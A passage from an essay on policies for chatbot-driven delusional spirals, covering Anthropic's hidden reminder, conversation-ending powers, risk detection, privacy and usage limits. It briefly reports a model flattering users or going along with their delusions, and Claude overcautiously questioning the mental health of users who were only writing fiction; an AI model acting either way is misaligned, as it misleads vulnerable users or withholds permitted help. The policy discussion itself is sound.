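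In 2025, Anthropic began adding a hidden reminder to long conversations in its Claude app. According to copies that users extracted, the reminder instructed the model to avoid flattery, watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and raise any concerns openly. Users could continue the conversation with its context intact. But some complained on forums that Claude had suddenly turned cold or critical, or had questioned their mental health when they were only writing fiction or developing an ambitious idea. Forum complaints don't show how often this happened, but the calculation above suggests that most people who received the reminder were well.

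Tests of similar measures have had mixed results, so it's unclear whether a reminder would work. In Shnaidman's experiments with small models, a high-priority warning about the user's pressure rarely undid the effect of that pressure. In simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, giving GPT-5 the user's current risk score reversed the trend towards delusional language. Unlike that score, a reminder that depends only on conversation length gives the model no new information about the user. If the reminder is hidden, users may also think that the chatbot has judged them personally.

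In August 2025, Anthropic allowed some Claude models to end a conversation as a last resort against persistently abusive users, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose conversation was ended could immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

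A company could extend this power to delusional spirals. Unlike a fixed turn limit, the model could then end the conversation about the secret code and let the one about tax returns continue. But a model that has gone along with a delusion may fail to detect it, so a separate model would have to make the decision. The user would also know that the chatbot had ended the conversation because of what they believed, which is very close to the ending that Morrin warns about.

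### Privacy and autonomy

Supporters of universal limits can reply that a time limit can be enforced without reading anyone's conversations. Detecting risk requires software to examine everyone's most private conversations, and sometimes people read them too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. One former member used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Users in this case lost privacy, and help often still came too late.

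This is a good argument for universal limits, but it is weaker than it looks. Companies already scan messages for misuse, and they would still need to detect suicidal users in conversations that never reach a limit. Software can also change a chatbot's reply without storing the result of a scan or showing the conversation to an employee. Much of the harm to privacy comes from keeping and sharing records. Singh and Garofalo recommend deleting data by default, but they also want records of when a system detected risk and what it did next, so that independent reviewers can find failures. A company could partly meet both recommendations by recording that an alarm occurred without keeping the conversation.

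Universal and targeted measures also restrict people's freedom in different ways. A universal limit treats everyone alike, so nobody has to prove they are sane to keep talking. But it overrides the choices of thousands of adults who are doing nothing dangerous, and equal treatment does little for a teenager who loses a place to write stories. A targeted measure leaves most people alone but may treat a healthy person as ill, with no obvious way to appeal.

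Universal limits also lose their privacy advantage if they become hard to evade. They don't require the company to check ages, as a limit for children does. But a daily limit that applied across chatbots, as Germany's deposit limit applies across casinos, would need a shared record of when each person uses a chatbot and for how long.
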